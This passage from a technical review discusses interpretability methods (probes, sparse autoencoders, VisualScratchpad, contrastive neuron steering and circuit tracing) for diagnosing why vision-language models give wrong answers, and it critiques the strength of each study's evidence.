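The upper bound is much less informative. Blurring the background raised the detection rate on LLaVA's errors only from 86.5% to 88.8%, so the bound is about 97%.

The part of the assumption about absent evidence is the easiest to doubt. A plate's visual tokens might rank "white" highly simply because they show a plate, even if its colour is unreadable. The probe would then detect colour evidence that isn't there, while noise could remove both the colour and the plate's appearance, which served as the cue. That would make the lower bound too high. The researchers chose noise mild enough to keep the object identifiable, so the weakened images retain some real evidence and the assumption is safer.

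The claim that most errors are utilisation failures is fairly robust to violations of the assumption for LLaVA, but more fragile for Qwen. The probe found no evidence in 15.6% of LLaVA's errors. At least half of LLaVA's errors are therefore utilisation failures if the probe finds no evidence in at least 31% of the errors that lack it, because 1 − 0.156/0.312 = 50%. For Qwen, the threshold is 60%.

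### What the rate counts as unused evidence

The correct word can score highly even when the wrong answer ranks above it. In the invented traffic-light example, "red" scored 0.9 although "green" ranked above it at the lamp. If the classifier accepts such a pattern, it counts the error as a utilisation failure even though the visual tokens already favoured the wrong colour. A better encoder might still be the right fix.

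The labels are another source of doubt. To fit the annotations into a short list of options, Veikherman and colleagues merged several words into one, and "octagonal" and "diamond shaped" both became "triangular". A model that calls an octagonal sign "round" is therefore marked wrong, and a probe trained on the same labels may well find evidence for "triangular". The colour labels have milder problems, since "tan" became "brown" and "silver" became "gray". A useful check would be to count how many of the errors a person would also call errors.

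The attention experiment gives the diagnosis some independent support, because it corrected errors about twice as often when the probe had detected the evidence as when it had not. The researchers multiplied the attention weight of every visual token on the object by about 7.4, at every layer and head, then rescaled the weights to sum to one. This also made 4.7% of the previously correct answers wrong. The difference in correction rates could partly reflect easier images, on which both the probe and the correction are more likely to succeed.

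Studies of other tasks also suggest that models can encode visual evidence without using it correctly. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) examined errors such as calling a blue banana yellow, and found that the hidden states encoded "blue" almost as strongly as when the model answered correctly. In LLaVA-1.5-13B, the encoding was stronger when the model answered incorrectly. In *Anchored, Not Graded* (2026), linear probes on the vision tokens explained 83–99% of the variation in the slant of a textured surface, depending on how slant was defined, but the models failed when asked about the slant.

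VELens was tested on only three attribute types and two 7-billion-parameter models, and annotators supplied the location of every object. Questions about relations or counts would need a different probe, because finding a cat and a dog does not establish which is on the left. Veikherman and colleagues also exclude questions that need outside knowledge, because a wrong answer might then come from missing knowledge.

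### Failing to see or failing to know

Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, asked four models of 7 to 12 billion parameters for facts about pictured celebrities, landmarks, logos, paintings and species. To make sure the image mattered, they dropped every question that any of the models could answer when shown a blank white picture, which left 6,979 questions.

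They labelled each case by asking the same model follow-up questions. To check recognition, they asked whether the picture showed the correct person, place or species, then repeated the question with three wrong names. If the model didn't say yes to the correct name and no to all three wrong ones, they labelled the case an "unknown entity". If it recognised the entity but got the fact wrong, they put the name into the question, asking "What year was Tom Cruise born?" instead of "What year was this actor born?". If the model then answered correctly, they labelled the case an "unrecallable fact", and if it was wrong again, an "unknown fact".

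The datasets excluded bad images by design, so the researchers made some by degrading recognisable pictures in steps with blur, noise and compression until the model stopped recognising the entity. They labelled the result a "visual-evidence failure".

Unknown facts were usually the largest group, at 51–64% of the species questions and 37–38% of the others. Unrecallable facts made up 13–21%. They are a kind of utilisation failure that VELens can't detect, because the model recognises the actor and can state his birth year when it reads his name, but doesn't connect the two. Vo and colleagues cite interpretability studies that attribute this failure to the model identifying the entity too late in its layers to look up the fact.

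They then trained probes to predict each label before the model had written anything. The probes used hidden states from four middle and late layers, taken at either the last image token or the last eight tokens of the prompt, and some also used attention weights. The score below is the area under the precision–recall curve, averaged over the four models and multiplied by 100. Unlike with ROC-AUC, the score for random guessing depends on how common the positive cases are.

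| What the probe predicts | Best internal feature | Score | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the model recognise the entity? | Last image token | 86.7 | 74.5 |
| Is the entity unknown, or the image degraded? | Last image token | 97.0 | 31.4 |
| Will a model that recognises it answer correctly? | Last eight prompt tokens | 62.7 | 29.6 |
| Is the fact unknown, or only unrecallable? | Last eight prompt tokens | 53.5 | 49.8 |

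In the test that produced the 97.0, every image in one class was artificially degraded and none in the other was, so a detector of blur and compression could score well without any information about what the model had failed to see. The researchers warn against extending the result to natural failures such as occlusion or odd viewpoints.

The last row matters most for telling whether a model lacks the knowledge or fails to retrieve it, and the probe barely beats guessing there. The follow-up question that names the entity is far more informative and needs no access to the model's internals. It is still imperfect, because a model may pass the yes/no recognition check when it has only roughly identified the entity.

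Vo and colleagues also used the predictions to choose a repair. Another model, GPT-5, restored the image, named the entity, rewrote the question or supplied the relevant fact, and accuracy rose by 31–39 percentage points. In most settings, supplying facts produced the largest part of the gain. Facts would help with many questions even without the diagnosis, so a fairer test of the diagnosis would compare these gains with those from assigning the same kinds of help at random.

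### Evidence that a model reads but cannot combine

A model can correctly report every relevant fact in an image and still give the wrong answer. In *All the Facts, Still the Wrong Answer*, Dai, Wang and Xie (2026) showed models a grid of cards, each with a price, a weight, a colour and a list of compatible items, and asked them to choose a set that met all the constraints. With eight cards, Qwen2.5-VL-3B answered every question about the individual cards correctly in 362 of 400 grids, but chose a valid set in only 5.8% of those 362.

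Model size didn't fully explain the difficulty. Gemma-3-27B read every card correctly when it saw them one at a time, but chose a valid set from eight cards only 19.75% of the time. Giving it the same facts as text raised this only to 33.5%, so much of the difficulty had nothing to do with vision.

If a model cannot add up three prices under a budget, VELens would have to classify the error as unused evidence, even though directing more attention to the cards would probably do little to help. "Utilisation failure" covers everything that can go wrong after encoding, from a misdirected attention head to poor arithmetic, so the diagnosis rules out a better encoder as the repair but doesn't identify which other repair is needed.

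### Can the model use what a probe finds?

The main objection to this line of work concerns the probes. *What do your logits know?* (2026) notes that probing measures whether information is available in a representation, not whether the model causally uses it. Calling an error a utilisation failure implies that the model could have used the information but didn't, and a successful probe doesn't establish that it could have. The probe is a classifier trained on its own labels, so it may learn to extract a pattern that the model's later layers cannot use.

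*Seen but Unsaid* (Zhang, 2026) directly tested whether a model fails to see the evidence or fails to use it. Each question showed a marked shape in one image and four candidates in another, and asked which candidate matched. On squiggles copied exactly from one image to the other, Qwen3-VL-8B chose correctly 41% of the time. A probe that compared the model's hidden states at the annotated locations was right every time, so the model seems to have left much of the evidence unused.

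But that comparison is unfair, because someone specified the location the probe should read, and the copies were identical down to the pixel. A probe restricted to the position where the model writes its answer reached 64%. Zhang also corrected for any preference the model might have for particular answer letters, and a gap of 21 points remained. VELens has a similar advantage because it reads colour only from tokens that an annotator has marked. The object probe partly offsets this by checking that attention from the question goes to the right region.

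Next, Zhang edited the hidden state at the answer position. Removing the directions that the probe reads, or amplifying them up to fourfold, changed accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points. Other edits to the same layer could change the model's answers. Pushing it strongly towards a different answer letter changed 3–4% of them, compared with at most 0.4% for random directions. Editing the probe's directions also had no effect on a photograph-matching task that the model mostly got right, so even its correct answers there didn't come from the signal that the probe had found.

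Information can also become unusable in later layers. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained a small vision transformer to count shapes, then copied hidden states between images with different counts. In the last layers, probes could recover the total from the tokens on the shapes with over 90% accuracy, but swapping those tokens' states no longer changed the answer. In the middle layers, the swaps did change the answer, even though the probes recovered little. Probing can therefore miss states that affect the answer and find information in states that don't.

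Dai and colleagues found a similar cut-off in a language model. They used four-card problems that Qwen2.5-VL-3B solved in their original version but failed when one wrong card was made more tempting. They then replaced the hidden states of the whole altered prompt with those from the original. This restored a valid answer in 88% of cases at block 24 (of 36), but in only 3% at block 27. By block 27, the model had apparently already extracted the information it needed from the prompt.

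This complicates the results from VELens, which combines evidence from all layers. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, evidence for colours and objects rose sharply near the end of the network. A visual token's hidden state after the last layer can't affect the answer, because no later attention head can read it. The same information must have been in the earlier layers in some form, because visual tokens receive nothing from the question, but the attention heads there may not have been able to use it in that form. VELens would give a more convincing rate if it used only the layers where visual tokens still affect the answer.

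Other evidence suggests that models do depend on the hidden states where a probe succeeds, at least for simple attributes like those studied in VELens. *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail* (2026) replaced the hidden states at the diagram positions where probes were most accurate with an average over the dataset. All four models became worse at naming the colours and shapes of nodes and the colours of edges. This is a weaker test than Zhang's edit of a few directions, though, because replacing a whole hidden state removes much more than the probe's signal.

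A repair experiment better supports the idea of usable evidence. On a harder task, matching the same part on two different objects, Zhang found the necessary information in the visual tokens but not at the answer position. Training 0.02% of Qwen3-VL-8B's parameters, in attention heads that compare the images, raised its accuracy from 43% to 71%. Training the same number of randomly chosen heads in the same layers raised it to 68%. The encoder had supplied enough information for a much better answer, and a small change to the language model let it use that information.

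Given this objection, a positive probe result is poor evidence that the correct answer was already available inside the model and that a small intervention would have been enough to produce it. Consistent with this, three quarters of evidence-positive errors persisted despite extra attention. A positive result is still decent evidence that the vision encoder captured the relevant visual information.

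### From a rate to a single answer

Suppose VELens estimates a rate of 84.4% for a model, and the model calls a red light green. The rate is an average over errors on many kinds of object, and a distant lamp a few pixels wide is unlike the average object, so the chance that "red" was in the visual tokens may not be 84.4%. The theorem's bounds also apply to the whole set of errors, so they don't give the chance for this one.

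Running the probe on this image is better, but the meaning of a positive result still depends on how common the evidence is in that type of error. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the probe gives a positive result for 95% of errors that contain the evidence and 30% of errors that don't. If 80% of comparable errors contain the evidence, the probability that it is present after a positive result is 0.76 / (0.76 + 0.06), or 93%. If only 40% of errors on tiny objects contain it, the probability falls to 0.38 / (0.38 + 0.18), or 68%. Nobody has measured the false-positive rate for real errors, and it may also vary with the size of the object.

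An intervention on the same image can narrow this down. One could raise attention to the lamp and check whether the answer changes to "red", then repeat the test with the lamp's colour removed from the picture. If "red" appears only when the colour is there, the visual tokens carried usable evidence. If it appears both times, the extra attention changed the answer for some other reason. If it never appears, the test is inconclusive, because the evidence may be missing or the intervention may have been the wrong one. Learned features offer another way to look for an unused cue in a single answer.

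## Which visual concepts were active when the answer went wrong?

A probe such as VELens can detect only the evidence it was trained to detect. A probe for colours, for example, can't show that a model has confused a walking frame with a wheelchair. Sparse autoencoders avoid this restriction because they learn thousands of visual concepts from unlabelled images. When a model answers wrongly, a researcher can look up which of these concepts were active on the image.

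### From neurons to features

The simplest way to find out what a neuron responds to is to collect the images that activate it most. Often these images have little in common. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (Pach, Karthik et al., 2025) gives the example of a "polysemantic" neuron that responds to both cellphones and rulers. If this neuron is active on a photograph that the model has misdescribed, the encoder may have detected a phone, a ruler or something else that activates the neuron. A common explanation, the superposition hypothesis, is that a model represents each concept as a combination of neurons, so every neuron helps represent many concepts.

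A sparse autoencoder tries to recover the concepts from these combinations. Lim, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *VisualScratchpad*, trained one on CLIP, the vision encoder in many LLaVA models. For the vector *z* that CLIP computes for one image patch, the autoencoder calculates

h = ReLU(W_enc z)

ẑ = W_dec h

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The vector *z* has 1,024 entries, while *h* has 32,768, one for each feature. Every feature has a direction, which is its column in *W_dec*, and the reconstruction *ẑ* is the sum of these directions, each scaled by its feature's activation in *h*. Training adjusts both matrices to minimise

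‖z − ẑ‖² + λ Σ_j h_j

The squared error keeps the reconstruction accurate. The sum makes activity costly, so most features end up at zero on any one patch.

A model with two neurons shows why this separates concepts. A phone activates both neurons, a ruler activates only neuron A and a parrot only neuron B. A patch that activates both neurons at strength 2 could show a phone, or a ruler next to a parrot. If every feature direction has length 1, describing the patch as a phone takes one feature at about 2.8, whereas describing it as a ruler and a parrot takes two features at 2 each, or 4 in total. The penalty is therefore lower for the phone. The phone is usually the right reading, but it is wrong for the rare patch that shows a ruler and a parrot.

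Pach and colleagues measured how focused a unit is by averaging the similarity between the images that activate it, giving more weight to those that activate it strongly. The best original neurons in CLIP scored 0.01. The best autoencoder features scored 0.57–0.86, even when the autoencoder had no more units than the original layer. In a user study, people judged which of two sets of images was more focused on one thing, and their choices matched the score 79% of the time. However, with about 20 features active at once, the autoencoder's reconstruction captured only 66.8% of the variation in CLIP's vectors, so the cause of an error could lie in the part that no feature describes.

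The features have no names after training, so a researcher looks at the images that activate each feature most (Pach and colleagues used 16) and names it after what they share. Software can also write these labels, but that raises other problems, which a later section covers.

Labels based on a feature's top images can mislead, so it is safest to treat them as hypotheses. *Beyond Semantics* (Ro, Choi and Kim, 2026) points out that a "dog" feature might respond to the whole animal or only to the texture of fur. The location of the activation can also mislead, because attention layers mix information across the image. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (Han, Kim and Kwak, 2025) describes a "despair" feature that was most active on a patch of bare floor. Propagating relevance from the feature back to the image highlighted spilled pills elsewhere in the picture.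 About 14% of the 100 features inspected at layer 22 of CLIP had this kind of mismatch. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that trained CLIP features don't always look clearly more coherent than features from an autoencoder with random weights.

### How VisualScratchpad connects features to an answer

VisualScratchpad is an interactive tool for examining these features while a vision-language model answers a question. Lim and colleagues attach the autoencoder to the vision encoder because visual tokens become harder to interpret after passing through the bridge and the language model's attention. They trained autoencoders for six of CLIP's layers. Features in early layers mostly stood for colours and simple textures, those in middle layers for objects, and those in deep layers for whole scenes. The case studies use layer 18, where the features matched objects well.

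Many of the features active on an image have nothing to do with the answer. To rank them, the tool takes the attention from one text token to each image patch and averages it over all layers and heads of the language model. The score of feature *j* for text token *t* is then

s_j(t) = Σ_p a_p(t) h_{p,j}

where *a_p(t)* is the average attention to patch *p* and *h_{p,j}* is the feature's activation there. Consider an invented image of 576 patches in which a "sky" feature has activation 2 on 400 patches and a "glove" feature has activation 5 on ten. A plain average ranks sky far ahead, at 1.39 against 0.09. If 60% of the attention falls on the glove patches and 10% on the sky, the weighted scores are 3.0 for the glove and 0.2 for the sky.

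Because an answer usually has several tokens and a concept usually involves several features, the tool builds a heatmap with text tokens as rows and features as columns. It removes the top 2% of features by average activation and by how often they are active, since these tend to mix unrelated concepts. Then it keeps the 20 highest-scoring features for each token and groups features whose scores rise and fall together across the tokens.

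Removing a single feature often has little effect because the concept remains in a related one, so the user can set a whole group of features to zero and run the model again. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a similar difficulty with an aircraft classifier. Blurring the image regions where selected features were active showed that those regions mattered to the predictions, but the individual features did not necessarily cause the predictions on their own.

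Lim and colleagues demonstrate the grouping on an underwater photograph. The model's caption covered four topics, the heatmap contained four matching groups, and removing each group deleted only its own topic from the caption. This is encouraging, because general damage to the image would have affected the other topics too.

The edited model receives vectors rebuilt from the remaining features, but its output is compared with the original model's. Rebuilding the vectors loses some information even when no feature is removed, so the fairer baseline is the model's answer when the vectors are rebuilt from all the features.

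### The mitten, the walker and the duck-rabbit

Lim and colleagues present three cases, all with LLaVA-Next-8B. Two come from MMVP, a benchmark of image pairs that CLIP represents as very similar despite visible differences.

In one of the MMVP photographs, a hand in a mitten holds a cup. Asked whether the cup was on a surface or on a hand, the model answered that it was on a surface. Yet its attention covered the hand, and features for gloves, including knitted ones, were active. Lim and colleagues suggest that the visual concept "gloves" was poorly aligned with the word "hand", so the model made too little use of a cue it had encoded. When they changed the second option to a hand with a mitten, the model answered correctly.

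The correction shows that the model can answer correctly from this photograph, but it doesn't establish that poor alignment caused the error. The new question names the cue, which may have helped the model connect the glove features with the answer, or may have made the more detailed option more attractive whatever the picture showed. One could test this by asking the same reworded question about a cup on a table, such as the one in the photograph's MMVP partner. If the model still chose the hand with the mitten, the wording would be responsible. One could also remove the glove features while keeping the new wording. If the answer returned to "on a surface", that would show that the correction depended on those features. Lim and colleagues changed only the text in this case, so the evidence for the features' role is only observational.

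In the other MMVP case, an elderly person is standing with a walker, but the model answered that the person was sitting. It attended to the walker, and features related to chairs, wheelchairs and sitting were active. When the researchers removed these features, the answer changed to "standing".

This is better evidence, because the edit targeted the proposed cause and left the question unchanged. It supports the claim that the removed features contributed to the answer "sitting". However, the question offers only two options, so weakening the support for one favours the other. Removing the same features from a photograph of somebody who is sitting might also produce "standing". The edit therefore can't show that the features were misleading. We know that only because we can see that the person is standing.

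It also took two rounds of removal to change the answer. Removing more and more features will probably change the answer eventually, so it matters how often removing the same number of unrelated features would also change it. Lim and colleagues report no such control. Even if unrelated features rarely had this effect, the result would have two possible explanations. CLIP may have mistaken the walker for a wheelchair, or the "wheelchair" feature may respond to metal frames with wheels in general. In the second case, the encoder made no mistake and the feature's label is too narrow.

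For the third case, Lim and colleagues used the well-known drawing that people can see as either a duck or a rabbit. The model described a duck, although rabbit features were also active. After they removed the duck features and amplified the rabbit ones, the model described a rabbit.

"Duck" is a correct answer here, so the case isn't an error. It is meant to show that the encoder can represent an interpretation that never reaches the output, and the rabbit features that were active before the edit support this. The edit is weaker evidence, because amplifying a feature can introduce a concept that the image doesn't contain. Pach and colleagues gave LLaVA-1.5-7B a blank white image and asked for a short love poem. When they raised the activation of a "pencil" feature far enough, the model wrote about pencils. A stricter test of the duck-rabbit would remove the duck features and leave the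 rabbit features at their original strength. If the model then described a rabbit, the signal already in the image would have been enough to produce that description without amplification.

### Weak links between the features and the answer

VisualScratchpad uses average attention to identify which features matter, and Yu and Ananiadou's pillow example shows how this can go wrong. If a few heads carry the relevant information, averaging them with every other head in every layer can hide their contribution. A feature can also score highly just because it shares a patch with the one the model uses.

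In large vision encoders such as CLIP's, a few outlier patches, often in plain background areas, lose their local detail and store information about the whole image. Ro and colleagues shifted an image's crop by one patch and compared attention inside CLIP over the area shared by both crops. In CLIP-L/14, attention on ordinary patches moved by an average of 1.3 patch widths, compared with 4.4 for outlier patches. If the language model attends to an outlier patch, the tool may promote features that have little to do with anything visible there.

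LLaVA-Next-8B takes its visual input from layer 22 of CLIP, four layers after layer 18, so an active glove feature at layer 18 doesn't guarantee that the language model received usable information about a glove. Removing features at layer 18 does account for the later layers, because the edit has to pass through them to affect the answer. This is another reason to give the walker case more weight than the mitten case.

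Another training run could also produce a different list of features. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, trained several autoencoders on the same layer from different random starting points and matched their features by direction. Li then removed a feature and its match separately and compared how the encoder's output changed. Li counted the two effects as equivalent if they differed by at most half the size of the original effect. Between 12% and 70% of matched pairs met this threshold, depending on the encoder, the layer and the number of features. No pairs met it when the second autoencoder had random directions. Li used the encoders DINOv2 and SigLIP, so the figures may differ for CLIP.

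This makes an explanation based on one numbered feature rather fragile, and one based on a group of features may be more reliable. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found that features which don't recur across training runs can together span a space of directions that does, and that these features have little effect individually. One could check the walker case by training a second autoencoder, finding its group of sitting-related features and testing whether removing that group also changes the answer.

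Three chosen cases can't show how often LLaVA-Next fails in any of these ways, or how often the tool suggests a convincing but wrong cause. By contrast, *FailSAE* (2026) tested autoencoder features on whole datasets, using them to predict when CLIP would misclassify an image. The predictions had a ROC-AUC of 0.94 on the simple CIFAR-10 images and 0.81 on ImageNet. So the features carry information about failures, although predicting a failure is easier than identifying its cause.

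Lim and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't capture how the language model transforms the visual tokens, and that an interactive tool doesn't directly scale to large automated experiments. Transcoders, which the next section explains, partly address the first limitation.

### Contrastive Neuron Steering

In *Towards Interpretable Hallucination Analysis and Mitigation in LVLMs via Contrastive Neuron Steering*, Lyu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) use similar features to reduce hallucinations automatically. They call the features "neurons", but these are units of an autoencoder attached to the vision encoder, not neurons of the model itself. For LLaVA-1.5, the autoencoder has about 65,000 features. It limits activity by keeping only the largest activations, about 20 per input, rather than by using a penalty.

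When Lyu and colleagues listed the 20 most active features for each image in their analysis, ten of them appeared every time. These "always-on" features responded to general textures and patches of colour. The other places on the list went to "image-specific" features, such as ones for cats or grass. To see which type mattered, the researchers set each to zero and tested the model on POPE, the yes/no benchmark of object presence:

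| Features set to zero | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.6% | 85.0% |
| Always-on | 84.7% | 85.1% |
| Random, from outside the top 20 | 84.3% | 84.7% |
| Image-specific | 63.1% | 57.4% |

They conclude that image-specific features are the primary drivers of hallucinations. The table supports the weaker claim that these features carry most of the information about the image that the model needs. The random features came from outside the top 20, where activations are small or zero, so removing them was a very small change. A fair control would remove features with the same total activation.

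The two scores also imply that most of the new errors were missed objects rather than hallucinated ones, if F1 refers to the answer "yes". POPE asks about present and absent objects equally often, so we can calculate the error rate for each. The share of present objects that the model missed rose from about 13% to 50%, while the share of absent objects that it reported rose only from about 18% to 24%.

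Another experiment added increasing amounts of noise to the images. Hallucinations increased, and the active image-specific features changed while the always-on ones stayed largely stable. In one example, the activation of a camera feature fell from 10.6 to 0.8, and the model's description changed from a black Konica Minolta with a large lens to a close-up of a lens, and finally to a colourful patterned object. This links the loss of a feature to the loss of a concept, but noise also degrades everything else in the image.

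Contrastive Neuron Steering puts this sensitivity to noise to use. It runs the vision encoder on the clean image *v* and a noisy copy *v′*, and compares their feature activations:

Δz = z(v) − z(v′)

It sets the entries of Δz for always-on features to zero, then calculates the new activations as

z̃ = z(v) + λΔz

The decoder turns *z̃* back into visual vectors for the language model. The method worked best with λ = 1. In an invented example with that setting, a camera feature with activation 10 on the clean image and 4 on the noisy one would rise to 16, while a feature with activations of 0 and 3, respectively, would fall to −3. The method needs neither labels nor the correct answer.

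| Measure (without → with steering) | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen-VL | LLaVA-NeXT |
|---|---|---|---|
| POPE accuracy, random absent objects | 84.6 → 87.8% | 85.2 → 88.2% | 84.2 → 87.2% |
| POPE accuracy, absent objects that often co-occur with present ones | 75.9 → 79.2% | 82.5 → 85.9% | 79.4 → 82.6% |
| Captions with a hallucinated object (CHAIR) | 55.1 → 51.2% | 52.1 → 48.7% | 30.2 → 29.2% |

The gains on POPE are modest but consistent. The method doesn't seem to reduce hallucinations in captions just by making the model mention fewer objects. On AMBER, another captioning benchmark, the share of real objects that LLaVA-1.5 mentioned rose from 51.0% to 52.4%, while the share of responses with hallucinations fell from 36.4% to 34.7%. On HallusionBench, which includes visual illusions, the gains were below one percentage point, too small to mean much when the model samples its answers at random.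 The method adds only 14% to the running time. All the models date from 2023 or early 2024, and newer ones may not benefit as much, since LIME's gain was much smaller on Qwen2.5-VL.

Small values of λ gave little improvement, so passing the image through the autoencoder doesn't by itself explain the gain. The special treatment of always-on features matters less than the rest of the method. Without that treatment, 52.4% of LLaVA-1.5-7B's captions contained hallucinations, down from 55.1% originally.

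Lyu and colleagues examined individual errors by editing features by hand. When LLaVA-1.5 described a black apple in a fruit bowl as red, a strawberry feature was unusually active. Suppressing that feature changed the answer to "black", but so did amplifying two apple features, so these results don't identify the strawberry feature as the cause. In each of three other pictures, the model reported an object that wasn't there (a dog, a tennis ball and a fork). Each time, a feature for the missing object was active, and suppressing that feature changed the answer to "no".

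Their own steering examples show why a change to "no" is limited evidence. In a photograph that contained a dog and a chair, suppressing the matching features removed both from the description. Since suppression works on real objects as well as hallucinated ones, it shows that a feature influences the answer but not that its activation was spurious. The edits can also be extreme. Inserting a dog into a complex scene through one feature took a weight of 500, when most of an image's leading features have activations of 5 to 15. Using three dog features took a weight of only 20 each, which again suggests that one concept is spread over several features.

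The benchmark gains don't confirm the diagnoses of these individual cases either, because the automatic method never identifies a strawberry or fork feature as wrong. It amplifies whatever features the noise weakens, which could include a false fork feature. For questions that an image cannot answer, *Dr. No* (2026) instead steers features associated with abstaining or committing to an answer, so that the model can decline rather than guess.

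## Can the path from the image to a wrong answer be traced step by step?

VisualScratchpad can show that wheelchair features were active in the vision encoder when a model answered "sitting", but not what the language model did with them. Circuit tracing is meant to fill this gap with a graph for one output token. The nodes are features, and the edges are their contributions to one another on the path from the image and prompt to the answer. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) developed the current form of the method for text-only models. *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models* (Yang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) adapted it to Gemma-3-4B, an open Google model with about 4 billion parameters.

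### How a model becomes a graph

Contributions are easy to trace when every step only adds vectors or multiplies them by fixed numbers, because the total then splits exactly into parts. MLP layers don't meet this condition because a neuron's output isn't proportional to its input. Attention heads don't meet it because they recompute their weights for every input, and normalisation steps don't because they divide each hidden state by its own size.

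The solution for MLP layers is the transcoder. It has the same form as a sparse autoencoder, but instead of reproducing its own input *x*, it has to reproduce the output that the MLP layer computes from *x*:

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

TC(x) = W_dec z + b_dec

Training minimises the squared difference between TC(x) and MLP(x). Yang and colleagues keep only the 48 largest entries of *z* at each token position and set the others to zero. Each remaining feature adds its column of *W_dec*, scaled by its activation, to the hidden state. With autoencoders alone, the path from a feature before an MLP layer to a feature after it would still run through thousands of neurons, which the transcoder replaces with a few dozen features.

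Attention and normalisation stay as they are, but the researcher freezes them. This means running the model once on the prompt, recording the attention weights and the sizes used for normalisation, and treating them all as constants. A head then simply passes on weighted copies of what it reads. The contribution of a source feature *s* to a later feature *t* becomes

A_{s→t} = a_s × w_{s→t}, where w_{s→t} = d_sᵀ J e_t

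Here *a_s* is the activation of *s*, *d_s* is the vector *s* adds to the hidden state, and *e_t* is the vector *t* responds to. The matrix *J* describes how frozen attention and normalisation carry a vector from *s* to *t*. The product *w* is called a virtual weight because the model doesn't store it. *DifFRACT* (2026), which applies the method to an image generator, notes that the connection between two features is the same for every input when the path runs through MLP layers alone. Attention makes a graph specific to one prompt.

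The total input to a feature is the sum of the edges that reach it, plus a constant. Suppose we trace why a model calls a red traffic light "green", and the graph has three nodes: two features at the image patches that show the lamp, and a "green" feature at the position where the model writes its answer. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Source feature | Activation | Virtual weight | Contribution to "green" |
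|---|---|---|---|
| "Traffic light" | 4 | 0.5 | +2.0 |
| "Red" | 3 | −0.2 | −0.6 |

The "green" feature receives 1.4 in total. It is active because the traffic light raises its input more than the lamp's actual colour lowers it. The graph predicts that removing the "traffic light" feature would reduce the total to −0.6, leaving the "green" feature inactive, and that removing the "red" feature would increase the total to 2.0.

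Transcoders are only approximations, so the real total will usually be different. Say it is 2.3 in the original model. The missing 0.9 comes from whatever the transcoders failed to reproduce, which at each layer and position is

e(x) = MLP(x) − TC(x)

The graph includes these leftovers as error nodes. They have edges going out but none coming in, so Ameisen and colleagues say they "pop out of nowhere". In our example, an error node would supply nearly a third of the positive input (0.9 out of 2.9), and nobody could say what it stood for. It would also change a prediction, because "green" would stay weakly active, at 0.3, after we removed "traffic light".

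With the error nodes included, the rewritten model produces exactly the same output as the original. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out that this holds only for the given input, because the errors are specific to it. The match also doesn't show that the features are right, since the error nodes guarantee it however bad the transcoders are. In an extreme case, Ameisen and colleagues tried to trace why a text model refused a malware request written in scrambled capitals. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, and they couldn't trace the refusal back to its origin.

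### The hand with six fingers

Yang and colleagues gave Gemma-3-4B an image of a hand with six fingers and the prompt "The number of fingers in the image is". The model continued with "5".

The graph contained a direct path from the visual tokens, through features associated with the number five, to the output "5". The path seemed to depend on a visual feature that represents both the look of a hand and the number five. Yang and colleagues conclude that the sight of a hand activates "five" and that the model doesn't really count. If so, this is a shortcut as well as an error. Some features for the number two were also active in the upper layers, which the researchers guess is because hands come in pairs.

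Their explanation of why the model didn't answer "6" is less consistent. In the main text, they write that hand features strongly activate the circuit for "five" while visual features for the digit "6" are suppressed to the level of unrelated numbers. They attribute the error to both the encoder, which emphasises generic "hand" content, and the language model, which amplifies it. But in the supplement, they report no feature for "six" in the graph, and a logit for "6" no higher than for other digits such as 7 or 1.

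These observations don't establish suppression. A feature is suppressed when one part of the model stops it from becoming active after another part would have activated it. Ameisen and colleagues list as a limitation that the method's graphs normally show only active features. The "six" could also be missing because the encoder didn't register the extra finger, the transcoders never learned a feature for six, pruning removed that feature, or the information is in the error nodes.

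In the supplement, Yang and colleagues lean towards blaming the encoder. When they traced a simple addition problem shown as an image, they found features that respond to groups of three objects, but no such features appeared for the hand. The language model can therefore represent some counts. This is suggestive, but a feature for groups of three is little evidence about whether the model can represent six. The graph also begins at the visual tokens, so it doesn't cover what happened inside the encoder. Extending it backwards may be difficult. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) reports that replacing MLP layers in an image encoder worked well for the last few layers, but performance degraded when all layers and all tokens were included.

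Ameisen and colleagues found suppressed features in a text model by comparing pairs of prompts, one with a known name and one with an unknown name, and focusing on features active in at least one of the two. The same approach could work here by comparing the hand with a picture of six pencils. If a "six" feature is active for the pencils, the transcoders have learned one, so its absence for the hand is informative.

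One could also remove the hand-and-five feature and see which other digits rise. If "6" rose above "7" and "1", the model probably had some evidence of the sixth finger, but the feature outweighed it. If all the digits rose equally, the evidence probably never reached the answer position. Yang and colleagues describe no intervention on this picture, so their account of the error rests entirely on reading the graph.

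### Changing Mars to Earth

The intervention they do describe concerns a correct answer. They traced the prompt "This is the planet" once with a picture of Mars and once with a picture of Earth. Then, in the Mars run, they suppressed the visual features for Mars in the middle layers and activated the Earth features they had found in the other graph. To set feature *i* to a chosen value *v*, they changed the hidden state *h* at that position:

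h ← h + (v − z_i) d_i

The later features and the final output all changed to Earth-related concepts. The change in the later features suggests that the edit took effect along the path in the graph and didn't just push the output towards a word.

However, the experiment suppressed the Mars features and activated Earth features at the same time. Activating Earth features might produce "Earth" whatever the picture shows, just as a strong "pencil" feature made LLaVA write about pencils when the image was blank. Suppressing only the Mars features would show whether the original answer depended on them. It would also help to know how often suppressing the same number of unrelated features changes the answer. Yang and colleagues judged the results by inspection and gave no success rates.

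They also ran all their experiments on the model with transcoders in place of its MLP layers. The Mars result therefore shows what controls the replacement model, which might reach the same answer in a different way from the original Gemma. Ameisen and colleagues treat a graph as a set of hypotheses and test them by perturbing the original model. In their text model, one feature's influence on another in the graph correlated at 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature.

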